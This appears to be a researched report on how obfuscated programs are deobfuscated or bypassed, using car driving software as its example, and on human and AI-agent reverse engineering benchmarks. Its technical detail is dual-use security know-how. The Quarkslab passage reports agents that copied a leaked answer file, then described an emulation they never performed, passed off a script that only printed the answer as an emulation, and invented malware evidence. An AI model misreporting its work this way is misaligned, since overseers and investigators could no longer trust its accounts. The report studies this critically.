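Deobfuscation means turning an obfuscated program into a simpler one with the same behaviour. Researchers have automated much of it, and the obfuscated versions of `should_brake` are small enough to show how each method works. An analyst can also get what they want without deobfuscating the program. The published tests mostly use small programs on ordinary computers, and none of those described below involved driving software.

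### Running a program on unknowns

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of specific values to derive formulas for what it computes. For the flattened braking function, the tool starts with a gap of G and a speed of S. Block 3 sets `c` to 2S and the state to 7. Block 7 compares G with 2S, and since either could be larger, the tool follows both paths. The path for G < 2S returns 1, and the other returns 0. The state number has a specific value at every step, so the resulting formulas contain only the two-second rule and not the dispatcher.

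The same method removes opaque predicates. The tool passes each condition to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist. No value of `a` makes a(a + 1) odd, so the tool can delete the bogus branch and the one-second threshold in it.

In *Code Obfuscation Against Symbolic Execution Attacks* (2016), Banescu, Collberg and colleagues measured how much obfuscation slows such tools. They obfuscated 48 short programs in 39 ways, using the obfuscators Tigress and OLLVM. KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, still covered all the reachable code, though it took far longer on some versions than others. The researchers then generated more than 5,000 programs that each compare a calculated number with a stored one, much as a licence check does. The table shows how many times longer KLEE and another tool, angr, typically took to find an input that passes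 the check once the programs were obfuscated.

| Transformation | KLEE (median) | angr (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 opaque predicates | 0.97 | 1.72 |
| Encoded constants | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Disguised arithmetic | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Flattening | 1.15 | 3.77 |
| Virtualization | 1.53 | 7.32 |

A value of 1 means that obfuscation made no difference. The figures leave out programs that the tools couldn't solve within an hour, so they probably understate the protection somewhat. KLEE also had the advantage of working from source code. Even so, virtualization looks surprisingly weak in these results, given that it can make a program a hundred times slower.

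The researchers explain that none of these transformations adds a path that depends on the input. A better defence creates so many real paths that the tool can't follow them all, a problem called path explosion. One way to do this is to replace a simple copy of an input with a loop that counts up to the input's value.

```
function f1(a, b):
    low = 0
    repeat (b % 256) times: low = low + 1
    c = (b - b % 256 + low) * 2        // same as b * 2
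    if a < c: return 1
    return 0
```

At a speed of 2000, the loop runs 208 times. It can run from 0 to 255 times, and the tool treats each count as a separate path. Two such loops on different input bytes give 65,536 combinations, and five give about a trillion.

In tests for *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free*, KLEE explored each of 46 short programs in an average of 2.3 seconds. With five of the paper's obfuscating loops on every path, it failed to finish any of them within three hours. It also failed to finish seven larger programs, including ciphers and part of a bootloader, within 24 hours. The loops barely slowed the programs, whereas three layers of virtualization slowed them far more and stopped KLEE on only five of the 46 short programs.

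Analysts can use compilers to recognise and delete the simplest loops of this kind. The defender can then write the loops differently, and the paper gives several variants, including some that use recursion or MBA.

Banescu and colleagues propose another defence, in which the program decodes itself correctly only if its input meets a condition the maker has chosen. KLEE analysed a tiny password check in half a second, but took 83 minutes to find the password once they had protected the check this way. But if the input fails the condition, the program's behaviour is undefined. That may be acceptable for a licence check, but a braking function has to respond sensibly to every input.

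### Simplifying disguised arithmetic

MBA can slow a solver down. In Banescu's tests, it made the formulas that KLEE sent to the solver about 20 times larger. Analysts therefore use special methods to shorten an expression before sending it to the solver.

*TraceLift* (2026) uses one for linear MBA, in which the expression is a sum of bitwise terms, each multiplied by a fixed number. Any such expression with two inputs x and y equals

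c0 + c1·x + c2·y + c3·(x AND y)

for some four numbers c0 to c3. The tool finds them by evaluating the expression four times, with each input set to either 0 or −1. The disguised subtraction in the braking function was (a XOR m) + 2(a AND m), where `m` is the negative of the limit.

- With both inputs at 0, the result is 0, so c0 is 0.
- With a = −1 and m = 0, the result is −1, so c1 is 1.
- With a = 0 and m = −1, the result is again −1, so c2 is 1.
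- With both at −1, the XOR is 0 and the AND is −1, so the result is −2. The terms for `a` and `m` already account for that, so c3 is 0.

The expression therefore simplifies to a + m. Four evaluations are enough because a processor stores 0 as a row of zeros and −1 as a row of ones, so each evaluation tests every column of bits at once. The method works equally well even if the obfuscator has expanded the subtraction to fill a page.

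A defender can make the expression non-linear by multiplying bitwise terms together, so that the formula above no longer applies. Program synthesis may still work. A synthesis tool records what the expression returns for a sample of inputs, then tries short formulas until one gives the same results. If 5 and 3 give 8, and 10 and 4 give 14, then x + y is an early candidate. The length of the original expression doesn't matter, because the tool uses only its outputs. *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic* (2026) speeds up the search with graphics processors. However, a formula found this way can match every sample and still be wrong for some other input.

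Program synthesis also needs the obfuscated code to have a short equivalent, so a defender can hinder it by merging several operations into one complicated step. Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Report*, wrote that both commercial and academic obfuscators were vulnerable to symbolic execution, taint analysis and program synthesis. Their own design, Loki, disguises what each interpreter handler does, mainly with mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA).

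It is less clear how much MBA delays an analyst in practice. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* accepts that tools can simplify MBA expressions, but argues that doing so across a large program takes a lot of computing and manual work. That seems plausible, though the paper also proposes a new form of MBA and may overstate the difficulty. Simplifying the expression that hides a single threshold in a braking rule would take little work.

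### Separating a program from its interpreter

When a virtualized program runs, the processor executes some instructions that do the program's own work and many more that only run the interpreter. Taint analysis separates the two by marking the program's inputs and every value calculated from them.

In the virtualized braking function, the tool starts by marking the gap and the speed. The marks spread to the multiplication and the comparison, but not to the bytecode position `pc` or the instruction number `op`, which depend only on the bytecode. The tool then replaces every unmarked value with the number it had during the run, so the 2 stored in the bytecode becomes an ordinary 2 and the code reduces to gap < speed × 2.

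Trace slicing works backwards through a recording of a program's run. It starts from the result and keeps only the instructions that contributed to it, which removes any junk calculations the obfuscator added. VMPredator, a tool from Kim, Lee and Cho (2026), also uses recordings, combining them with memory analysis to extract meaningful pieces of virtualized code.

In *Symbolic deobfuscation*, Salwan, Bardin and Potet combined taint analysis with symbolic execution, then compiled the resulting formulas into a new program. They tested this on 20 hash functions, which turn an input into a short scrambled number. They obfuscated each function with 46 virtualization settings from Tigress, producing 920 samples. Every recovered program matched the original on 4,000 test inputs and was, on average, smaller. About 80 percent of the samples took less than five seconds each on a laptop, and the slowest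 took about 70 minutes.

They also tested their tool on the Tigress challenges, a public set of 35 virtualized hash functions in seven groups of five. Only the easiest group had a known solution. The tool solved that group and four others. Most of these 25 functions took seconds, but the five with two layers of virtualization took between five minutes and more than two hours. In one of those five, the tool reduced 140 million executed instructions to 320. The other ten functions generate machine code while they run, which the tool didn't support.

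These results apply much better to `should_brake` than to a whole planner. Hash functions often have only one or two execution paths, and the researchers expect complete results only for programs with fewer than about 100 such paths. Their tool also has trouble with intensive floating-point arithmetic, programs that do several things at once, and memory addresses that depend on the input. A planner that looks up each tracked vehicle in a list and scores hundreds of possible driving paths probably has all of these features.

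Extra layers of virtualization slow the analysis without making the recovered program less accurate. The analysis takes time in proportion to the number of instructions the program runs, and the protected program slows down in the same proportion. The hash function MD5 ran 10 times slower with one layer, 100 times slower with two and 6,800 times slower with three. Extra layers therefore suit a carmaker poorly, because an analyst can wait overnight for the analysis of one braking decision, but the car has to make that decision before the next frame.

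A defence with less overhead is to let the inputs influence the interpreter. For example, the speed can help determine which of several equivalent handlers runs next. The marks then spread to `pc` and `op`, so the tool can no longer discard them. The inputs must actually affect the interpreter, or taint analysis will remove their supposed influence with the rest. Van den Broeck and colleagues explain that opaque predicates built from the program's own data structures are hard to remove for a similar reason, because the program also uses that code for its own work and the code doesn't always give the same result.

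### Collapsing the interpreter without running it

Static devirtualization aims to recover everything the bytecode can do, including code that never ran during a recording.

Finding the interpreter's parts is a smaller task, and machine learning does it well. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code Through Automated Data Generation* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on code from Tigress to recognise dispatchers, handlers and other parts. The model labelled up to 99.8 percent of the test pieces correctly, though an automatic rule, not people, assigned the correct labels. The model doesn't work out what any handler does.

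Analysts can next apply ordinary compiler techniques, which replace calculations that always give the same result with that result and delete code that has no effect. *SATURN* (2019) combined such techniques with a solver to remove opaque predicates. The techniques also work on an interpreter if the tool treats the bytecode as fixed. In the virtualized braking function, `code[0]` is always 17, so the first round of the loop always reaches `case 17`, and the tool can delete the other cases from that round. The next position is 2, which also holds 17. After six rounds, only `return a < b * 2` remains.

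In May 2026, IDontCode and naci demonstrated this approach on Themida, a commercial obfuscator, in *Static Devirtualization of Themida*. Themida also disguises its bytecode and the addresses of its handlers. But once their tool treats a piece of bytecode as fixed, the decoding calculation has only one result, which gives the number and then the address of the next handler. The tool repeats this until it has removed the interpreter, and can put the simplified code back into the program.

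The two analysts had previously tried to identify each handler by its appearance, and found that any small change by the vendor could break their tool. They say the new method works on a wide range of Themida versions and, with minor changes, on VMProtect and several other products. It still needs knowledge of the particular interpreter to follow branches and function calls. It also doesn't support functions that reserve a varying amount of temporary memory on the stack, though the analysts say obfuscators seldom virtualize such functions.

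Branches can bring back path explosion. The tool described in *Pushan* (Sudhir, Basque and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by mapping a program's branches without working out which inputs lead to them. It visits each combination of code block and bytecode position only once per round of analysis, and records where execution could go next. One of the paper's test programs prints "Correct!" only if the input has a particular hash. A solver couldn't find such an input within three hours, even without obfuscation. Pushan still recovered both branches, because it didn't need the input.

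The researchers tested Pushan on 1,000 hash functions virtualized with Tigress, and on 14 functions from malware, open-source software and small test programs, each protected once with VMProtect and once with Themida. In 999 of the 1,028 cases, Pushan recovered a map of blocks and branches with exactly the same structure as the original's. The commercial tools, VMProtect and Themida, were harder, and only 17 of their 28 cases matched exactly. The least accurate map, for a function from an image library protected with Themida, was 47 percent similar to the original.

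The researchers also ran the recovered Tigress functions on 100 inputs each, because code with an exact map can still calculate wrong answers. Of the 1,000 functions, 956 passed every test. The older tool from Salwan and colleagues finished 647 of these functions within three days and produced 68 exact maps. Comparing maps puts the older tool at a slight disadvantage, because it writes out loops as repeated code, which changes the map even if the answers are right.

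Pushan is slow. The Tigress functions took between four and eight hours each on average, and one function protected with Themida took ten. The researchers had switched off every VMProtect and Themida protection except virtualization, and used an old version of VMProtect because they couldn't buy newer ones. Pushan also leaves MBA expressions in place, so an analyst may get a clear map of the code's blocks but find unreadable arithmetic inside them. This would happen if a maker disguised the arithmetic before virtualizing it, and the analyst would then need one of the simplifiers described above.

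### Going around the obfuscation

An analyst can sometimes try different inputs instead of analysing the code, as in the search for the two-second threshold. Banescu and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a one-byte number is greater than 127. Random inputs will soon reach both branches, however many layers of obfuscation surround the check. The researchers therefore advise makers to stop adding layers once trying inputs becomes faster than analysing the code.

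An analyst can take a single routine out of the driving software and run it in an emulator. This works best if the routine needs few inputs and produces something useful. A thief who runs the routine that decrypts the weights gets the weights without learning how the decryption works. A crash investigator could run the car's obfuscated code to decode its crash records. Emulation fails if the routine depends on something the emulator can't supply, such as a key locked in a separate security chip.

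Emulation is less useful to a competitor. Running a whole planner in an emulator on recorded traffic produces thousands of examples of how it passes cyclists, but doesn't show how it weighs one path against another.

Analysts can watch the program run in the car instead of building an emulator. Even a heavily obfuscated planner has to receive the positions of nearby vehicles and output a path that the control software can use. A competitor who finds these values in memory learns what information the planner uses and how often it changes its planned path. An owner who wants to unlock a feature can compare the messages between control units in a car that has the feature with those in a car that doesn't.

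Comparing two runs can also show where a decision is in the code. If an analyst records one run where the car brakes and another where it doesn't, the blocks that differ are a good place to start reading. Flattening doesn't prevent this, because the blocks still exist. In a virtualized program, the same handlers may run both times, so the analyst has to compare positions in the bytecode instead. Comparing the software before and after a security update can also reveal the flaw that the update fixed.

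An analyst who wants to change the car's behaviour may need to alter only one decision. In an example from Back Engineering's *VMProtect 2*, changing one value inside a virtualized routine made it return true instead of false, while the rest of the routine stayed virtualized. In a car, a similar target might be the check that decides whether a paid feature is on.

Some strong defences against deobfuscation don't help against an attacker who can edit the program. For example, a program can hash a licence code and compare the result with a stored hash, which a solver can't reverse in any reasonable time. Banescu and colleagues point out that such an attacker may disable the comparison. Obfuscation can make the comparison harder to find, but stopping the edited program from running requires a tamper check or a signature check.

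A competitor who wants the planning method itself can't easily go around the obfuscation, and neither can an investigator who has to show that the software doesn't do something. Sudhir and colleagues faced the investigator's problem with a program that 28 of 72 antivirus products flagged as malicious. The program used a function protected by VMProtect to decrypt a script. They could have run the program and taken the script from memory, but that wouldn't have shown whether the function also did something harmful under other conditions. Pushan recovered the function in 85 minutes, and they found nothing harmful in it.

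An investigator might want similar evidence that a car has no hidden rule to drive more cautiously during official tests, but getting it would be a much larger job. The functions that Pushan recovered from VMProtect and Themida had at most 274 instructions before obfuscation, and a driving stack has vastly more. An end-to-end system could also have learned such behaviour in training. The behaviour would then be in the weights, where none of these deobfuscation tools could find it.

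## How long does obfuscation delay skilled people?

Some deobfuscation tools finish in seconds, but a person still has to find the protected routine, choose a tool and make sense of its output. The most direct way to measure how much obfuscation delays people is to give them protected programs and time them, but only 20 of the 571 papers that De Sutter and colleagues surveyed describe experiments with people.

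### Students with an afternoon

Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the behaviour of hackers while performing attack tasks*, discuss earlier experiments in which some of them asked students to understand and change decompiled Java programs, a small racing game and a chat client. Some students got obfuscated code and others got the same code unobfuscated. The 2009 experiment had 32 participants and the 2014 series had 74. The survey lists four hours as the duration of both.

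In the 2014 series, renaming functions and variables hindered the students more than opaque predicates did, even though renaming is the simpler technique. That result probably doesn't carry over to driving software. Decompiled Java normally keeps its original names, so renaming removes a lot of information, whereas a C++ compiler discards most of the names anyway.

### Professionals with 30 days

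Professional attackers can rarely take part in controlled experiments, according to Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2017) in *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks*. The researchers instead studied reports from professional penetration testers. Three digital security companies in Aspire, an EU research project, had each protected one of their own Android apps and asked a team to break it.

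| App | Lines of source code | The team's task |
|---|---|---|
| Media player (Nagravision) | 6,487 | Get around the copy protection |
| Licence manager (SafeNet) | 58,283 | Forge a valid licence key |
| One-time passwords (Gemalto) | 338,103 | Generate valid passwords without credentials |

Each team worked on its app full time for 30 days. According to the survey, the teams had six professionals in total, and each app had seven to nine layers of protection. Their work was much closer to a determined attack on a car's computer than the students' work was.

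The teams first looked for the small part of the program that mattered, rather than deobfuscating everything. Their clues included readable text, familiar libraries, and the program's file reads and writes. One team called static analysis of the obfuscated libraries "difficult at best" and dropped it.

Teams met other obstacles when they ran the apps. One app had already attached a debugger to itself, which prevented the team from attaching its own. To study this defence, the team wrote a small program with similar protection. Another team changed the emulator and the operating system's core so that the anti-debugging check no longer worked. Teams also waited for encrypted code to decrypt itself, or took functions out of the app and ran them separately. Android's own limits on file size and network access, which were unrelated to the protection, also hindered the teams.

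The professionals did sometimes undo obfuscation, for example by using symbolic execution to identify opaque predicates. But they usually considered this laborious and looked for a way around it first. They kept estimating the work each route would take and chose the easiest. Ceccato and colleagues conclude that even a weak protection is worth adding if it makes an attack look like more work. That seems right for an attacker who has other targets, but a rival carmaker that wants one particular planner may be harder to deter.

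The researchers also recommend protections that make analysis tools produce wrong results. A skilled analyst notices a gap in a disassembler's diagram of the program and fills it in, but may rely on a false connection for some time before suspecting the tool.

The paper doesn't report whether the three teams reached their goals. Several of the steps it quotes clearly worked, including one that extracted a cryptographic key, but it gives no success rate. The researchers asked the teams what share of their time each activity took, but no team provided this. The study therefore offers very little evidence of how long professionals take to attack protected software, though it is good evidence of how they do it.

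### An amateur and eight small programs

Aspire also published eight programs, each with 78 to 209 lines of source code, and offered €200 to the first person to break each one. Every program contained a secret key of 64 random characters. Protection made the programs much larger, with up to 5 MB of code in the binaries.

One hobbyist reverse engineer broke five of the eight programs, despite having little experience with Linux or with ARM processors, the type found in most phones. One of the five used virtualization, and he recognised its interpreter as a modified version of a public one. He compared the two to find what the researchers had changed. Elsewhere he found that a cipher treated each block of 16 bytes separately, which made it easy to attack by trying possibilities. He also reused methods that had worked on earlier programs.

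All five programs that the winner broke ran entirely on the attacker's machine. The three that survived each depended on a server, which supplied missing code or data, checked for tampering, or tested the key one character at a time. Server-based protection may be much stronger, but the winner also reported trouble with a networking library, probably because of how he had set up his device, so he may never have got some of these programs running properly. The prize was also only €200, and few experts would spend weeks on an attack for that amount.

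The researchers asked him how much time he spent on each program, but the paper doesn't report his answer.

### Fifteen people and 20 virtualized functions

*ShieldedCode* (Mo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates and times for twelve graduate students in computer security and three professional reverse engineers who analysed 20 virtualized functions. They had 30 to 45 minutes per function to work out the algorithm and write equivalent pseudocode. The study compared two commercial products, VMProtect and Themida, with the researchers' own method, in which a language model writes the virtualized code.

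| Protection | Success rate | Mean time of successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.3 minutes |
| VMProtect | 67% | 3.4 hours |
| Themida | 58% | 3.9 hours |
| ShieldedCode | 17% | 14.7 hours |

These times don't fit the stated limit of 45 minutes. The mean for VMProtect is 204 minutes, which would be impossible if the researchers had enforced the limit.

The paper doesn't explain how the reported times fit the time limit. They may be totals for all 20 functions, in which case the limit would be 15 hours and 14.7 hours would just fit. But the unprotected functions would then have taken an average of 37 seconds each, which is hardly enough time to read one and write the pseudocode. The researchers may instead have let people continue past the limit, or extrapolated from partial results.

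The success rates may also rest on very few people. They exactly match eight, seven and two successes among the 12 students. If that is how the researchers counted, the results for VMProtect and Themida differ by only one student, and the 14.7 hours is an average of two attempts. With eight successes out of 12, the true success rate for similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 90 percent.

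The last row of the table shows Mo and colleagues' own method beating two established products, so they have an interest in the result. They also say that some of the rival models' scores in another comparison are estimates based on "architectural capabilities", which is a poor substitute for running the models. A more basic problem is that their method usually breaks the program, so a carmaker can't use it. Only 27 percent of the generated programs passed their tests on the first attempt at the lightest level of protection, and only 15 percent did at the heaviest.

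The study still suggests that virtualization makes a function much harder to understand, because everyone succeeded with the unprotected functions and many attempts on the protected ones failed. But a carmaker shouldn't base its plans on 3.4 hours or any other time in the table.

### What researchers measure instead

Most papers that propose a new obfuscation method don't measure how long it delays people. De Sutter and colleagues looked at 248 papers that implemented obfuscation for legitimate software. Of these, 79 percent measured its overhead, such as slower or larger programs, but 37 percent didn't measure its strength. The most common measure of strength was code complexity, which 48 papers used. Only 15 measured how much effort people needed to defeat it or how often they succeeded.

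The potency measure relies on complexity scores, which are quick to calculate but easy to inflate with useless code. Ceccato and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Sutherland's group, which found that scores calculated from source code poorly predicted how long people took to attack the binary. The attackers' expertise better predicted whether they got the right answer.

Another problem is the use of toy programs, which in the survey are small programs, usually with one function, such as a sorting routine. More than half of the test sets in papers on legitimate software include them, and more than half of those sets contain nothing else. Toy programs are fine for testing whether a tool can simplify obfuscated arithmetic, but less useful for estimating how long obfuscation would delay someone analyzing a planner, because the analyst doesn't have to search for the function that matters. In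 a driving stack, that search could take most of the analyst's time.

Only three of the experiments with people involved professional experts in software protection, and only five papers described experiments that lasted a working day or longer. Few of the experiments combined more than two protections, although commercial products routinely do.

Testing students probably exaggerates the delay, because they are slower than experts, while using small programs with one layer of obfuscation probably understates it, because these are easier to reverse engineer than commercial software. The published experiments don't show how large each effect is, so nobody can correct for both. None of the experiments described here used driving software.

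### Why one average isn't enough

An average over successful attempts leaves out the people who failed, who probably faced the longest delays. For example, we can take the VMProtect result at face value and assume that eight of the 12 people succeeded in an average of 3.4 hours. If the other four would have needed 20 hours each, the average for all 12 would be 8.9 hours. If they would never have succeeded, an average for all 12 can't be calculated.

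A test of obfuscation could report the share of analysts who had succeeded after an hour, a day, a week and a month, and how many were still trying when the test ended. This would also show whether a few people finished very early. Medical researchers use a similar method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, plotting the share of patients surviving at each point in time.

The early finishers matter most to a carmaker. Suppose that each capable analyst has a 5 percent chance of breaking a protection within a month. If 20 of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

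1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64 percent.

The typical analyst in this example would need more than a year, yet the protection will probably fail within a month. Real analysts aren't fully independent, because they share tools and read each other's work. If they all need the same missing tool, they may all fail for a long time and then all succeed soon after someone publishes it.

A carmaker therefore needs to estimate how many people will try to reverse engineer its code, as well as how skilled they are. Hundreds of people might try to bypass a check that blocks a popular paid feature, while only a few rival companies with larger budgets might want to study a planning method.

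### How long games last, and how long cars do

Computer games provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Denuvo is a commercial protection that combines heavy obfuscation with checks that tie a game to a licensed computer. Groups that crack games release the results publicly, so the delay is easy to calculate. Denuvo protected *Rise of the Tomb Raider* for more than six months after its PC release in January 2016. It protected *Resident Evil 7*, released a year later, for about five days, and *Assassin's Creed Origins*, released in October 2017, for about three months.

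Three well-known games aren't a representative sample, but they show how much the delay can vary between versions of one product. The delay also depends on factors other than obfuscation. A popular game attracts more attempts, a group that has just cracked one game has a head start on the next, and a game may remain uncracked because nobody skilled wanted it enough. Cracking a game also only requires making it run without a valid licence. The closest equivalent in a car is unlocking a paid feature, which is much easier than learning how the planner works.

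Three months of protection may be enough for a game, because many people buy it in the first few weeks, but a car can stay in use for a decade or more. If a protection has a constant 2 percent chance of being broken each month, the chance that it fails is about 6 percent within three months and 91 percent within ten years.

The real chance would change over time. It might fall as people lose interest in an old model, or rise as deobfuscation tools improve. An analyst can also copy the software today and wait for better tools, and the maker can't prevent this by updating the cars later.

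Updates help protect some secrets, such as a planning method that the maker soon replaces. An update can also move the check on a paid feature and obfuscate it differently, so existing unlocking devices stop working. But updates don't help if the stolen material stays useful, as a good set of weights might, or if a key is built into the hardware and the maker can't replace it.

### One success, many users

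How much one analyst's success helps others depends on what that analyst produces. Others can copy extracted weights without repeating any of the work. They can use a device that unlocks a feature without understanding how it works, as the drivers in South Korea did. A written explanation of the planning method would save a rival most of the reverse engineering, though its engineers would still have to adapt the method to their own cars. In each case, a test that times people working alone greatly overestimates the delay for everyone after the first analyst.

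Professionals often plan for this kind of reuse. Ceccato and colleagues found that the three teams put a lot of effort into preparing tools and automating their attacks so that others could repeat them. The amateur did more by hand, which was quicker for such small programs.

A carmaker might hope to limit reuse of an attack by obfuscating the software differently for each car. Aspire tried something similar with its eight programs, giving each participant a copy with its own key and random variations in the code. The researchers checked that these variations didn't call for different attacks, so someone who had broken one copy could have broken another by repeating the same steps. For a car, repeating an attack that first took months might take an hour. To make that much harder, the maker would have to vary the type of protection as well as its random details, and test every version.

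## How well does obfuscation hold against AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. In reverse engineering, it uses the same decompilers, debuggers and emulators as people do. One person can run dozens of agents at once, overnight. A carmaker that expected three rival teams to study its planner may therefore have to prepare for hundreds of attempts, and one success could be enough to reveal how the planner works.

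Tests from April and September 2026 produced very different results, partly because the models improved and partly because the tests used different programs and protections.

### Models that could only read

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, the April 2026 benchmark that combines up to six transformations, tests the simplest arrangement, in which a language model gets the decompiled code of an obfuscated binary and tries to simplify it. The models are older and have no tools, so they can't run the code or check a guess. Such a model has to recognise the disguised subtraction in `should_brake` by reading it, while an agent could evaluate the formula four times and see what it does. The benchmark is a useful baseline for reading ability, but it probably understates what an agent can do.

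In CREBench, also from April, models try to recover a hidden "flag" from small cryptographic programs with three levels of obfuscation. GPT-5.4 recovered 59 percent of the flags. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) argues that this test is too easy. CREBench's programs average 526 lines, 39 of the 48 are slight modifications of open-source projects, and the obfuscation does little more than disguise text.

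### Claude Opus 4.6 against Tigress

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes a one-week project from April 2026 that used much stronger obfuscation. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a small program that checks an eight-character password. The program scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with eight stored bytes. The password itself isn't stored, so the agent has to understand the scrambling and reverse it.

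The test used 22 versions of the program, one unprotected and 21 obfuscated with Tigress. The agents had a decompiler and could write scripts, but they couldn't run the program. Another copy of Opus supervised them and stopped any that seemed stuck.

Two runs hung for technical reasons. Of the other 20, the agents solved eight (40 percent), including the unprotected version. Of the 19 obfuscated versions, they solved seven, made up of four of the six with one transformation and three of the six with two. They fully solved none of the seven with heavier combinations.

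The researchers then took six of the obfuscated versions that the agents had solved and repeated the test with Tigress's most aggressive settings.

| Protection | Cost, default settings | Cost, aggressive settings | Minutes, default | Minutes, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.43 | $0.36 | 2 | 2 |
| Disguised arithmetic | $0.47 | $0.71 | 2 | 4 |
| Flattening | $1.27 | $1.69 | 7 | 10 |
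| Virtualization | $6.00 | $5.07 | 25 | 26 |
| Encoded constants and disguised arithmetic | $1.08 | $1.21 | 6 | 7 |
| Flattening and disguised arithmetic | $1.47 | $6.60 | 8 | 35 |
| Virtualization and disguised arithmetic | $3.85 | $5.96 | 19 | 28 |

The agents solved all six again. The cost of solving the unprotected program changed between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The only large increase in cost, by a factor of 4.5, came from combining flattening with disguised arithmetic. Elastic attributes this to flattening producing one enormous function, whereas Tigress's virtualization produces small handlers that a model can read one at a time.

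The agents failed on all four versions that generated their code at run time, which isn't surprising, since they couldn't run the code. With two layers of virtualization, an agent worked out the outer interpreter but used up most of its budget before it reached the inner one.

These failures are weak evidence that the protection would hold against a determined attacker. The supervisor ended most of the failed runs after they had cost $2 to $6, and Elastic expects that more money and some guidance might have been enough for them to succeed. Spending $6 per file matters to a company that scans thousands of suspicious files, but a rival carmaker that wants one planner could easily spend a thousand times as much. An agent that can execute programs could also use an existing tool, such as the one by Salwan and colleagues, which has already handled two layers of virtualization.

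### Going around the protection, and making up the story

Quarkslab's agents had more freedom, with emulators and debuggers as well as the usual static tools. *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, from August 2026, describes their attempts to recover hidden strings from programs for ARM processors. Most of the agents ran on Opus 4.6 and the later ones on Opus 5. Quarkslab set a limit of 80 minutes because agents had been taking about 45 on average to recover strings from protected code.

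The agents worked in nearly the same way each time. They located the encrypted strings and the code that decoded them, copied that code into a script or ran it in an emulator, and read off the answer. They did not undo the flattening or the opaque predicates. Human professionals in the Aspire study also looked for this shortcut.

Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation isn't broken, because no agent ever deobfuscated anything. But Quarkslab designs protection itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and one of its own examples doesn't quite support it. An agent copied out a mixed Boolean-arithmetic expression and found that the input didn't affect the result. The agent had simplified the expression to a constant, which is deobfuscation on a small scale. More importantly, the agents often got the strings, and a thief who wants the key to a car's encrypted weights doesn't need to make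 the code around it readable.

The agents' accounts of their work were much less reliable than their answers, and sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. One agent found a file of answers that the researchers had left in its workspace by mistake, returned the correct strings, and described an emulation it had never carried out. Another worked out the answer legitimately by a different method, but the script it presented as an emulation of the program only printed that answer. Several mistook the program's debugger checks for signs of malware, and sometimes invented evidence for it.

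This would be a serious problem for a crash investigator, who has to show a court how the software reached a decision. It matters less to a thief, who can load the decrypted weights into a car computer and see if they work.

### SRE-Bench: larger programs that no model has seen

Spence and colleagues built SRE-Bench because agents may recognise public programs from their training data, and because most test programs are tiny. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs, which they keep private and which average about 16,900 lines of code. Four are games, four are file compressors, four handle network protocols, four imitate malware, and three are firmware for an invented microcontroller.

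Each binary comes with six tasks, and software checks the results. For a compressor, the agent has to write a decoder that restores six archives exactly. For a game, it has to trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play, which requires understanding the code that controls them. Sixteen of the programs have eight unprotected and eight protected builds each, and each firmware program has two builds, for a total of 262 binaries and 1,572 tasks.

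A side experiment shows how much a program's size and novelty matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved all eight builds of a new 1,100-line compressor for about 90 cents each. It also solved all eight builds of a version of gzip, a well-known public compressor, in which the researchers had changed about 200 lines. Those builds cost about $2 each. The model solved seven of the eight builds of the full-size private compressor, at about $31 per build. An agent might likewise recognise any open-source libraries in a driving stack and concentrate on the carmaker's own code.

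### What protection changed

SRE-Bench uses 44 protection techniques written for the benchmark and combined into eight presets. All the presets encrypt the program in small blocks, each with its own key. Some decrypt everything at the start, while others decrypt a block only when the program reaches it and encrypt it again later. The program also checks for debuggers and changes to its code, and uses the results to calculate the keys. An analyst who attaches a debugger gets a wrong key and meaningless code, with no obvious check to remove. Four presets fetch a key from a licence server each time the program runs.

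The suite also includes a virtual machine, but it runs only the loader, the code that decrypts and starts the program. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard page, lists "virtualized control flow" among the protections, which could suggest that the program's own logic is virtualized too. Because the virtual machine runs only the loader, SRE-Bench mainly tests encryption and anti-debugging. It is weaker evidence about a planner whose own code has been flattened, virtualized and filled with disguised arithmetic. Some of the programs do contain small interpreters, though, and to complete all six network-protocol tasks, an agent has to work out what a piece of private bytecode does.

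In the public-facing test, each of eight models had up to six hours and 500 steps per binary. "Fully solved" in the table is the share of binaries on which the agent completed all six tasks, counting only binaries for which it produced a gradable result.

| Model | Binaries graded, of 262 | Fully solved | Mean score on protected binaries, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | 5.73 |
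| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | 2.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Protection reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score from 4.69 on unprotected binaries to 2.50 on protected ones built in the same way. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 5.33 to 0.32, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10 points. Protection multiplied the cost per point by 1.5 for Astra and by 3.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It stopped most models almost completely but mainly raised the cost for Astra, the best model, which spent an average of $13.50 and 18 minutes per binary.

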